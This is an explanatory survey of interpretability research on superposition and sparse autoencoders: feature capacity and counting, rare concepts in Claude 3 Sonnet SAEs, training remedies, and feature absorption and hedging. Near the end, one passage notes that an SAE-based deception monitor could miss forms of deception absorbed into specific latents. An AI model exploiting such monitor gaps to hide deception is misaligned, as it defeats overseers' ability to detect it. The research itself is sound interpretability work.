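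with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 cut to 1. The number λ (lambda) is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. When k is 3 or less, each extra bit of capacity is worth more than the last, so splitting a dimension never pays and the most important features take whole dimensions.

Rarely active features have high kurtosis. If a feature is on with probability p and then takes a random value from an interval centred on zero, k is 1.8/p, which passes 3 when p falls below 0.6. Four features of unequal importance in two dimensions would get these capacities:

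| Importance | On more than 60% of the time | On 10% of the time | On 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The columns differ in how often the four features are on, but the variance of each feature stays at 1. The table therefore shows the effect of making every feature sparser, but not what happens to a single rare feature among common ones.

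The arrangement of features also varies between networks. In the network that Elhage and colleagues studied, capacities often stayed at 1/2 because the features formed opposite pairs. The network that Scherlis and colleagues studied spread its partly stored features over one large group. In that arrangement, a single neuron can respond to many features, which makes the neuron harder to interpret.

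A network can store a feature even when the feature's capacity is low. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* includes a network with 160 features and 20 dimensions, in which each feature is off 99% of the time. Every feature had a capacity of about 0.08, so the study's cut-off of 0.1 would have marked all 160 as dropped. Yet their directions were longer than those of fully stored features in a network with enough dimensions for every feature. The network had stored all 160, with slight overlaps among many of them.

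### Counting features without knowing them

The formula for capacity requires the direction of every feature, which researchers know in a toy network but not in a real one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which tries to undo superposition, and count features from the activity of its latents. They add up how strongly each latent is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ, and the number of effective features is

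F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares count as four effective features. If one has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, they count as only 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means that the layer holds more effective features than neurons.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks that passed 20 features through five neurons. Counts from the SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values from the networks' weights. They also tested it on networks that reversed or sorted short sequences. Features in these networks are probably on too often for superposition to work. As the researchers narrowed these networks, the count never rose above the number of neurons, and the networks eventually failed at the task.

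In an early layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 512 dimensions per layer, about 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes. The paper gives two figures for the number of effective features in this layer, 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, or roughly 11 and 20 per dimension. Both are much lower than the number of active latents because latents with little activity add little to the effective count.

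This makes the measure a poor guide to rare features. A model could lose thousands of them with almost no change in F. The count also depends on the SAE. With a very weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as the SAE got wider. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing counts only between networks measured with the same settings.

### Overlap and adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an input that cause a large error. When features are in superposition, an attacker can slightly raise many features whose directions overlap with that of a target feature, and the small false readings of the target add up. Elhage and colleagues tested the toy networks with changes of up to a tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

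If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, then adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that it did in their toy networks, although eliminating superposition took attacks 80% as large as the inputs. Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers and found that adversarial training could increase or decrease superposition. The number of effective features rose by as much as 100% with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Networks with only eight hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a much deeper network, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in some late layers quadrupled.

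Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust to attack by adding features if they have spare capacity and by pruning features if they don't. That would mean more robust networks don't always have less superposition. But the changes are relative to each network's feature count before adversarial training, so a doubling need not mean that features outnumber neurons. F also rises when activity spreads more evenly over the same latents. Attacks might still work by exploiting overlap between features, even in a network whose count went up.

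More direct evidence comes from controlled classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues built and Shi and colleagues review. Attacks on these classifiers followed the overlaps between classes. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps vanished and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that overlap can make a network vulnerable, but it does not show how much of ordinary networks' vulnerability comes from overlap, since they may have other weaknesses.

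### A dimension is not a number of bits

Bereska and colleagues describe superposition as a rate-distortion problem, in which the width of a layer limits the information it carries about the input. The comparison is helpful but not exact, because width alone does not limit information. One dimension can hold both yes/no features without any error if the network stores h = f₁ + 2f₂, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. A decoder with one extra layer can then calculate

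f₂ = ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2)

f₁ = h − 2f₂

The toy network cannot use this code because it has only one ReLU for each reading. Its errors come as much from its simple decoder as from having too few dimensions.

Converting dimensions into bits requires an assumption about precision. Shi and colleagues give the limit for a layer in which each dimension ranges from −R to R and two values must differ by at least δ (delta) to be distinguishable. With m dimensions, the layer can carry at most

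m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits

A dimension that ranges from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01 can hold about 7.7 bits. With steps of 0.0001, it can hold about 14.3 bits.

Even then, a limit on width and a penalty on rate would favour different codes. Suppose each of the two features is on 1% of the time. Storing one takes a rate of 0.081 bits, and storing both in opposite directions takes 0.160 bits. Both options use one dimension, so a limit on width gives almost no reason to leave out the second feature. Under a penalty on rate, the second feature adds about as much to the penalty as the first, and the two options remove practically the same amount of error per bit.

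The number of effective features, F, is not a rate either. A thousand yes/no features with equal shares of the total activity give an F of 1,000. If exactly one is on at a time, identifying it takes about ten bits, but if each is on half the time, independently of the rest, recording them all takes 1,000 bits. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the minimum number of neurons for a code without interference, citing Shannon's theorem on lossless coding. But that theorem concerns the average length of messages, not the number of neurons needed to carry them. When only one feature is on at a time, ten on/off neurons would be enough, or a single neuron with a thousand distinguishable levels.

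Rate and width depend on the number of features in similar ways. Recording which k of d features are on takes roughly k log₂(d/k) bits when k is much smaller than d. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements, gives a similar formula for width. With suitable directions and a decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of h, a multiple of k log(d/k) dimensions is enough to recover the features exactly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that a standard recovery method fails sharply below about this width, and that researchers have used this limit to estimate the capacity of superposition. Adding many more rare features therefore requires little extra rate or width if the number on at the same time stays the same.

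The number of dimensions needed also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear decoder to read every combination of k active features accurately, the width must grow almost as fast as the square of k. Linear and ReLU decoders differ even with two features in opposite directions. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the ReLU decoder explains 99% of the variance of each, but the best linear decoder explains only half, and making the features rarer does not help. A rare feature could therefore score poorly on a linear probe even if the network itself reads it almost perfectly.

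## Which concepts a sparse autoencoder found in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet and checked which concepts had their own latents. Chemical elements that come up often in text almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. The cutoff was a frequency of roughly one in N tokens, where N is the number of working latents. Either a shortage of latents or a shortage of training examples could produce this pattern. Later experiments suggest that the training method also matters.

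### From hidden states to latents

Unlike an autoencoder built for compression, an SAE can have far more latents than its input has numbers, as *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, explains. The input x is a hidden state of the model under study. The encoder gives latent i an activation

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

which is zero unless x extends far enough along the direction wᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up one direction, dᵢ, for each active latent:

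x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

If a language model stores features by adding up directions, as the toy network did, an SAE could in principle recover those directions without anyone knowing the features in advance.

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, keeps most activations at zero. It includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise halving every activation and doubling every dᵢ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

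Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to the hidden state whenever it is present, and one latent's vector dᵢ has the same direction and length 1. The activation that minimizes the loss is a − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² each time the feature appears. The Anthropic team set λ to 5. A feature of length 10 would then get an activation of 7.5, reducing its loss from 100 to about 44. A feature of length 2.5 or less would get no activation.

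Frequency plays no part in this calculation, because a latent adds nothing to the penalty while it is off. If the feature has probability p, the average benefit of its latent is p(a − λ/2)², which is small for a rare feature but never negative. So this penalty alone gives no reason to leave out a rare feature as long as there are latents to spare. (It can merge features or leave gaps in them, as the next section describes.)

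In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on hidden states from the middle layer of Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was at least 0.65. Many latents were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in total | Dead latents | Live latents |
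|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only 11 times as many live ones. Some of the "dead" latents may represent very rare concepts, since a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million. Rarity can't be the main explanation for the middle SAE, though. Even a concept that appears only once in 4 million tokens would be absent from the sample 8% of the time, but 35% of that SAE's latents were dead.

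### Looking for elements, cities and boroughs

To find out whether a concept had a corresponding latent, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responded to. A human rater then judged whether each explanation identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that mentioned such physicists, "especially" Feynman, barely passed.

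When asked, Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than the SAE had found.

The evidence is suggestive but indirect. A model can use all its layers to list the boroughs, while the SAE covered only one. The search also included only the five most active latents out of as many as a few hundred, so it could have missed an active latent specific to a borough.

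To examine frequency more closely, Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They preferred concepts that had unambiguous one-word names and that together covered a wide range of frequencies. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name, with a space on either side, in text resembling the SAE's training data.

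In all four categories, larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the SAE's number of live latents, or about one in a million tokens for the smallest SAE and one in 12 million for the largest. This threshold was similar across categories. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided.

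They extrapolated that finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents.

### Why the threshold falls as one over N

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law. In many collections, including the words of a language, the nth most common item has a frequency of about c/n for some constant c, so the millionth most common item is about a tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth.

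Suppose that concepts follow this law, that each one needs its own latent, and that all of them have the same effect on the hidden state. A latent then reduces the average error in proportion to its concept's frequency, so the best use of N latents is to keep the N most common concepts. The rarest of these has a frequency of

c/N

Doubling the number of latents therefore halves the threshold. The ten-slot code in the section on Gaussian signals dropped every rare feature for the same reason.

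The result depends on how steeply frequency falls with rank. If frequency were proportional to 1/√n, the threshold would fall as 1/√N, and the largest SAE would reach concepts only 3.4 times rarer than the smallest one did. It actually reached concepts about 11 times rarer, in line with Zipf's law.

An SAE of this kind can do well on average and still miss nearly all concepts. If there were a billion concepts and their frequencies followed Zipf's law, the 11.7 million most common would be only 1.2% of the total but would account for 79% of all occurrences. Each further doubling of the number of latents would add about 3 percentage points to the share of occurrences covered.

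Zipf's law accounts for the slope but not the constant. A threshold just below 1/N means that c is just below 1, which the derivation doesn't require. The measured frequencies are also rough. A search for "helium" between two spaces misses every mention before a comma or full stop, while a search for "lead" also finds the verb. A latent for a country is often active on descriptions that never name the country. Errors like these could easily shift the threshold by a factor of two or more. They matter less when comparing the three SAEs, because they affect all of them alike.

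A concept with a large effect on the hidden state is worth a latent at a lower frequency than one with a small effect, so a real SAE doesn't keep exactly the N most common concepts. This would help to explain why a concept's chance of having a latent rose gradually with its frequency instead of jumping from zero to one.

Common concepts can also take up more than one latent. The smallest SAE had a single latent for San Francisco, where the middle one had two and the largest had eleven more specific latents. Squared error can favour such splits. Suppose a concept is a thousand times more common than some obscure town, and the two have effects of similar size. An extra latent that removes just 1% of the error on the common concept then reduces the total error by ten times as much as a latent for the town would. The larger SAEs also added latents that were not subdivisions. Both had a group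 of earthquake latents near those for San Francisco, where the smallest SAE had nothing similar.

### What a missing latent leaves open

Templeton and colleagues warn that the SAE may still carry information about a concept that has no latent of its own. If one latent stood for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, the two together would identify New York City. They tested only for dedicated latents, so the 40% of boroughs without one may still be represented in the reconstruction.

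The researchers also could not tell whether the SAEs missed rare concepts because those concepts were rare in Sonnet's training data or because they were rare in the SAEs' own. The two datasets were very similar mixtures of text, so a concept rare in one was rare in the other. When an SAE has no feature for an obscure element, Sonnet may represent that element only faintly because its name seldom appeared in Sonnet's training data, or Sonnet may represent it well but the SAE had too few examples to learn it. Training an SAE on text with a different mix of topics would help to distinguish these explanations.

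Even if the fault lies entirely with the SAE, too few latents is only one possible cause. Suppose an SAE needs to see a concept k times before it can learn a latent for it. After T training tokens, it will have learned only concepts with a frequency above

k/T

If larger SAEs train on proportionally more data, this threshold also falls as 1/N, so the rescaled curves would coincide, as they did, whichever limit was responsible.

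Templeton and colleagues assumed that learning a latent takes a fixed number of examples of its concept, and concluded that the data needed to learn N latents grows in proportion to N. But they also found that as compute increased, the optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps. Scaling SAEs this way would leave fewer training examples per latent as the SAEs get larger. It minimizes the average loss, which rare concepts hardly affect.

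The cause matters to anyone who relies on SAEs to find rare concepts. SAEs missed one in an audit described in a later section. A wider SAE should help if latents are scarce, but it might just add dead latents if examples are scarce. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish between gaps in the training data, the way an SAE allocates its active latents, and encoder errors. They recommend testing the suspected cause while holding the others fixed.

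### More latents, same data

One way to do that is to widen an SAE without giving it more data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did so with photographs of birds in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. People had already labelled the photographs for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, so the researchers could check latents against a fixed list of concepts without relying on written explanations.

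They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the output of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. For each attribute, they looked for the latent whose active photographs best matched the photographs with that attribute. They scored the match by F1, which is 1 for an exact match and falls with misses and false alarms. They also tried groups of up to three latents, counting a group as active if any member was. Because a larger SAE is more likely to produce a good match by chance, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

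The study tested four types of SAE, which limit activity in different ways. Using groups of latents, two types matched the attributes best at widths of 256 and 512 latents. A third peaked at 2,048, and the fourth kept improving up to 4,096. All four stayed well below linear probes trained on the same CLIP output, so a simple classifier could detect the missing attributes in that output even though the SAEs did not represent them with clear latents.

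For the two types that peaked early, reconstructions of unseen bird photographs also got worse as the SAEs grew, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On a more varied collection of everyday scenes, larger SAEs gave better reconstructions. So the bird data also limited the results, because past a certain width it offered too little to train the extra latents.

A latent can also match a label by coincidence, for instance if it detects water and birds with a certain bill usually appear against water. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image-editing model to make 2,933 pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in a single attribute, such as a plain or a spotted breast. The SAE type whose match with the labels peaked at 2,048 latents did best on these pairs at a much smaller size, then got sharply worse as it was widened. Evidently, many of the latents that added matches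 as the SAE was widened did not represent the attribute itself.

Purple underparts are one example of a rare attribute, and none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matching latents showed them. The paper's explanation is that very few photographs in the collection have this attribute, so the SAE had too little to learn from. That may be right, but the SAE could also have run out of latents, since it had 256 for 312 attributes. Orange is a more common colour, but the latents matched to orange upperparts also responded to the wrong feature, activating on birds with orange on their undersides.

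### One latent per feature

The opposite test is to give an SAE enough latents for every feature and see whether it still misses the rare ones. This requires knowing how many features there are, which is possible only with artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, generates hidden states from a known list of features. By default, the feature frequencies follow a power law like Zipf's, because concept frequencies in natural data tend to do so.

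Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, used the benchmark to test a new training method. They begin with the reason that rare features are slow to learn. Suppose a latent's decoder direction is slightly wrong. Only inputs that contain the feature reveal the error, so if the feature has probability p, the average correction per training step is proportional to p. After t steps at learning rate η, the remaining error is roughly

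e^(−ηpt)

of what it was at the start. A feature that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

BeFOND uses the natural gradient, which rescales each update according to how often the latents are active, separately and together. For a single feature, this means dividing the update by p. The remaining error becomes e^(−ηt), so rare features improve as fast as common ones. The proof assumes that the activations stay fixed during the update and that the model's expected frequencies match the actual ones, so in practice the correction is only approximate.

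Most SAEs train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates and partly reduces the disadvantage of rare concepts. In a simplified setting, Vafaii and colleagues prove that the slowest direction under Adam still takes longer than the fastest by a factor of at least the square root of the ratio between the highest and lowest concept frequencies. If one concept appears on one token in ten and another on one token in 12 million, the slowest direction would take at least 1.2 million times as long as the fastest with plain gradient descent, and at least 1,100 times as long with Adam.

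The test data had 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and each SAE had as many latents as there were features. Feature probabilities ranged from 0.4 down to 0.0005. The score is the average F1 for detecting the rarest quarter of the features. The last column gives the score after the researchers changed three of the methods to keep more latents alive, for example by pointing dead latents at what the SAE reconstructed badly.

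| Method | F1 on the rarest quarter | Dead latents | F1 after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each latent) | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK (keeps the strongest activations in a batch) | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka (nests smaller SAEs inside larger ones) | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 |
| L1 penalty, as in the Sonnet SAEs | 0.52 | 149 | – |
| Repeated refinement of activations, with Adam | 0.73 | 570 | – |
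| Matching pursuit (picks latents one at a time) | 0.82 | 2 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 or 1 | – |

Several of the standard methods scored low because they made poor use of their latents and training examples. They had enough latents for every feature, and they weren't short of examples in the ordinary sense. Training used about 200 million inputs, so even a feature with a probability of 0.0005 appeared around 100,000 times.

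The correction for rarity explains only part of BeFOND's lead. BeFOND also refines its activations over many steps, so once one latent has accounted for part of the input, overlapping latents become less active. A standard encoder computes each activation in a single pass. Another method that refined its activations but trained with Adam reached 0.73 without the correction. However, when Vafaii and colleagues tuned versions of their own method with and without the natural gradient, the full version scored 0.28 after 1,000 updates, more than the versions with ordinary learning updates reached after 100,000.

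Keeping latents alive helped but was not enough by itself. The changed Matryoshka SAE did much better than the L1 SAE with 149 dead latents, even though it had 495. The changes also included new sparsity settings and a different learning-rate schedule. The researchers ran each changed version only once.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another remedy, which aims for latents that activate at a range of frequencies. In a synthetic test with 128 features, it recovered all of them when the chosen range covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% when it did not. This dependence on the chosen range is a serious weakness, because nobody knows the true frequencies of a language model's features.

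It is unclear how far the synthetic results apply to real models. A feature that occurs once in 2,000 inputs is 6,000 times more common than the concepts at the threshold of the largest Sonnet SAE. Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with up to 524,288 latents. On 113 classification tasks, the best single latent averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best of the other methods they trained. BeFOND matched a published SAE after 6 million training tokens, while the published SAE had used 8 billion. These scores don't measure performance on rare concepts specifically. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data.

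### Making a rare concept common

A more direct approach is to train the SAE on data in which the concept is more common. Suppose a physics concept occurs once in 10 million tokens of general text, and physics makes up a thousandth of that text. In physics text alone, the concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens. By the 1/N rule, an SAE trained on that text would need about 10,000 live latents to have an even chance of including the concept, instead of 10 million.

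Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, built specialized SAEs on this principle. They started with a general SAE of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2b and a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They then retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a large web collection and continued training the SAE on them. For comparison, they continued training the same general SAE on the unfiltered collection.

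At the same sparsity, the specialized SAEs preserved more of the model's ability to predict physics text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially on physics questions written in a different format from the papers. Training repeatedly on the seed itself improved results on similar papers but made them worse on the questions, probably because the SAE adapted to the style of the papers as well as their content.

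To measure coverage of rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent promoted most strongly in the model's output. They checked how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE covered many more of the rare tokens, which were often physics terms. This is a looser test than the one for Sonnet, since a token can be in a latent's top ten even if the latent represents something else.

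The number of latents stayed the same, so the gain did not come from adding more. But retrieval both provides more examples of each physics concept and makes other topics rarer, which frees the latents they occupied. The experiment therefore shows that retrieval helps, but it doesn't show whether the original problem was too few examples or too few available latents.

Their second experiment tested whether specialized latents help in editing a model. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed by detecting gender. They then switched off the latents most responsible for its use of gender and measured accuracy on the worst-scoring of four groups, which were male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The original classifier scored 24.4%. Retrieval for the specialized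 SAEs started from five biographies. To simulate an SAE with many missing features, the researchers also cut the general SAE down to its first 4,096 latents, then specialized a copy of this smaller SAE.

| SAE | Latents | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 32,768 | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% | 57.1% |
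| Specialized, cut down | 4,096 | 78.8% | 88.5% |

At full width, retraining the classifier removed nearly all of the specialized SAE's advantage. The advantage remained in the cut-down version, so specialization helped most when there were few latents. Because gender is not a rare concept, the result is better evidence that training on relevant text helps than that it recovers rare features.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the objective so that badly reconstructed inputs count for more. If L is the loss on one input, their tilted loss is

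(1/t) ln(average of e^(tL))

Suppose nine inputs have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 10. The ordinary average is 1.9. The tilted loss is 7.7 when the tilt t is 1 and approaches 10 as t grows, so training concentrates on the worst input. With specialized data, higher tilts led to better coverage of rare tokens. The latents also became broader, which made them better for detecting concepts but less precise for controlling them.

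Retrieval helps only someone who already suspects which subject the missing concept belongs to, because it requires a seed, which the tilted loss does not. In a test on simple children's stories, an SAE with only 64 latents, trained from scratch with a very large tilt, had lower errors on rare tokens and a slightly higher average error. But the method finds whatever the SAE reconstructs worst, which could be a rare and important concept or garbled text.

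## How sparsity penalties merge and absorb features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can distort a concept without dropping it. A latent for a general concept may fail to activate on some of its cases, and a latent for one concept may include part of another. Training favours these distortions because they reduce the number of active latents or the reconstruction error. They can affect rare concepts, but they usually depend most on how often two concepts occur together.

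### One latent in place of two

Suppose the concept "starts with S" is present on 10% of inputs, and the word "short", which implies it, is present on 1%. An SAE with a clean latent for each concept has to activate both latents on "short". If the latent for "short" also supplies the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" latent can stay off on that word.

| Input | Active latents if both are clean | Active latents otherwise |
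|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S (9%) | General | General |
| "short" (1%) | General and specific | Specific |
| Anything else (90%) | None | None |
| Average number active (L0) | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The two versions reconstruct every input equally well, so a sparsity penalty favours the second. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption and proved that it lowers the training loss. If a share δ of the general concept moves into the specific latent, the two activations on "short" add up to 2 − δ, which is lowest when δ is 1. The proof leaves out the length of the specific latent's decoder vector, which grows from 1 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The penalty used for Claude 3 Sonnet includes that length, but full absorption still lowers the penalty on "short" from 2 to about 1.41.

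Strictly speaking, absorption loses no information, because anyone who knows about the gap can check both latents. But someone who reads only the general "starts with S" latent will miss "short" every time. Looking at that latent's strongest examples won't reveal the problem, since they all start with S.

A specific word causes a gap like this only if it has its own latent. A rare word without one still activates the general latent, so the gaps occur with words common enough to have their own.

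In artificial data with four features, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature implied another. Absorption was sometimes partial when the general feature varied in strength. The general feature's latent then stayed weakly active alongside the specific one, and turned off completely only when the general feature was weak. Absorption also occurred in an SAE that caps the number of active latents instead of penalizing activations, because leaving one latent off lets another represent something else.

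### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, by giving it prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter and found the SAE latent that best matched each probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

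In one SAE, latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe direction as latent 6510's was, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" feature.

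Switching off latent 1085 affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching the latent off had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed first-letter information, not something else about the word "short".

Among the words that the probe identifies correctly, the absorption rate is the share for which all the main latents for the letter are off and one other latent clearly takes over. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including SAEs for two other language models. The rate was higher in SAEs that were wider or had a lower L0. These rates are probably underestimates, because they exclude partial absorption and cases where several latents take over together.

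Raising L0 did not solve the problem, and no SAE matched the linear probes. At low L0, the first-letter latents were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. Higher L0 let them catch more of the right words, but they also responded to more wrong ones.

First letters are convenient to test because the correct answer is always known, but absorption could matter more for other concepts, such as bias and deception, which Chanin and colleagues mention. A monitor that relied on one general latent for deception could miss forms of deception that are common enough to have their own latents.

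Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. Suppose k kinds of fruit are present at once, and each adds a shared "fruit" direction plus a part of its own with length α. Separate latents reconstruct the input exactly but cost λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. A single fruit latent costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. It is cheaper overall when

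λ > α²k / (k − 1)

If α is 1, the threshold is 2 for two fruits and 1.25 for five. With only one fruit present, the general latent is never better, because both options use one latent and the specific one has no error. In SAEs trained on artificial data, the switch occurred within one step of the predicted sparsity setting in 12 of 16 cases.

### Too few latents

An SAE with too few latents distorts concepts in another way, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. Suppose one latent has to represent both "starts with S" and "short". If it represents only "starts with S", the reconstruction misses the "short" part on 1% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.01. If its decoder vector also includes a tenth of the "short" concept, the squared error is 0.81 on "short" and 0.01 on the other S words, which averages 0.009 over all inputs.

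A tenth is the best amount because "short" makes up a tenth of the cases. The decoder has no information about whether a case is "short", so it outputs the mean, as it does for the weak components of a Gaussian signal.

Experiments with a single latent and two features followed the same logic. When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of the first's cases, the latent included about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second. When they were independent, the latent included only the first, but the decoder's constant term included the second at a strength of 0.2, its probability of occurring.

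Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now represent. They therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536.

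In one case, a single added latent came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute in such links.

Hedging leaves a trace of a missing concept in other latents, but the trace does little to help detect the concept because it appears whenever those latents are active, even when the concept is absent. Each rare concept adds little to a common latent because the concept is seldom present when the latent is active, but thousands of missing concepts could together add a lot of noise.

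Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption therefore makes hedging worse.

### Nested SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by changing the training objective. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested SAEs. The first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full width. The loss sums the errors from all these reconstructions.

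Suppose the inner SAE contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". If the general latent still fires on "short", the inner SAE has a squared error of 1, because the specific part is missing. If the specific latent has absorbed the general concept, the inner SAE reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents, but it now adds 0.01 to the average inner error.

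Bussmann and colleagues found that on artificial data with a hierarchy of features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered nearly all the true directions. They also studied a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 latents active on average, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones but slightly worse reconstructions.

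*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes results from SAEBench, a standard set of tests in which Matryoshka SAEs were usually best or nearly best at detecting concepts with a few latents and at removing chosen concepts. But nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs find the same features.

It can also increase hedging, because the inner SAEs are narrow. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner SAEs' errors less weight. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to a general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two effects can cancel with the right weight. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE.

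Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with five nested levels on Gemma-2-2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on three of the tests, but higher weights did better on a test of removing unwanted correlations. They could not fully explain this difference. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance merging and absorption for every concept.

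### The wrong number of active latents

Even an SAE with a latent for every feature will mix features if its L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial hidden states from 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025). An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features suffered most. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct.

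The mixtures gave better reconstructions. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct features had an error of 4.88. The study also proves that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct features even if it starts from them. Researchers commonly judge SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, so they could reject the correct SAE.

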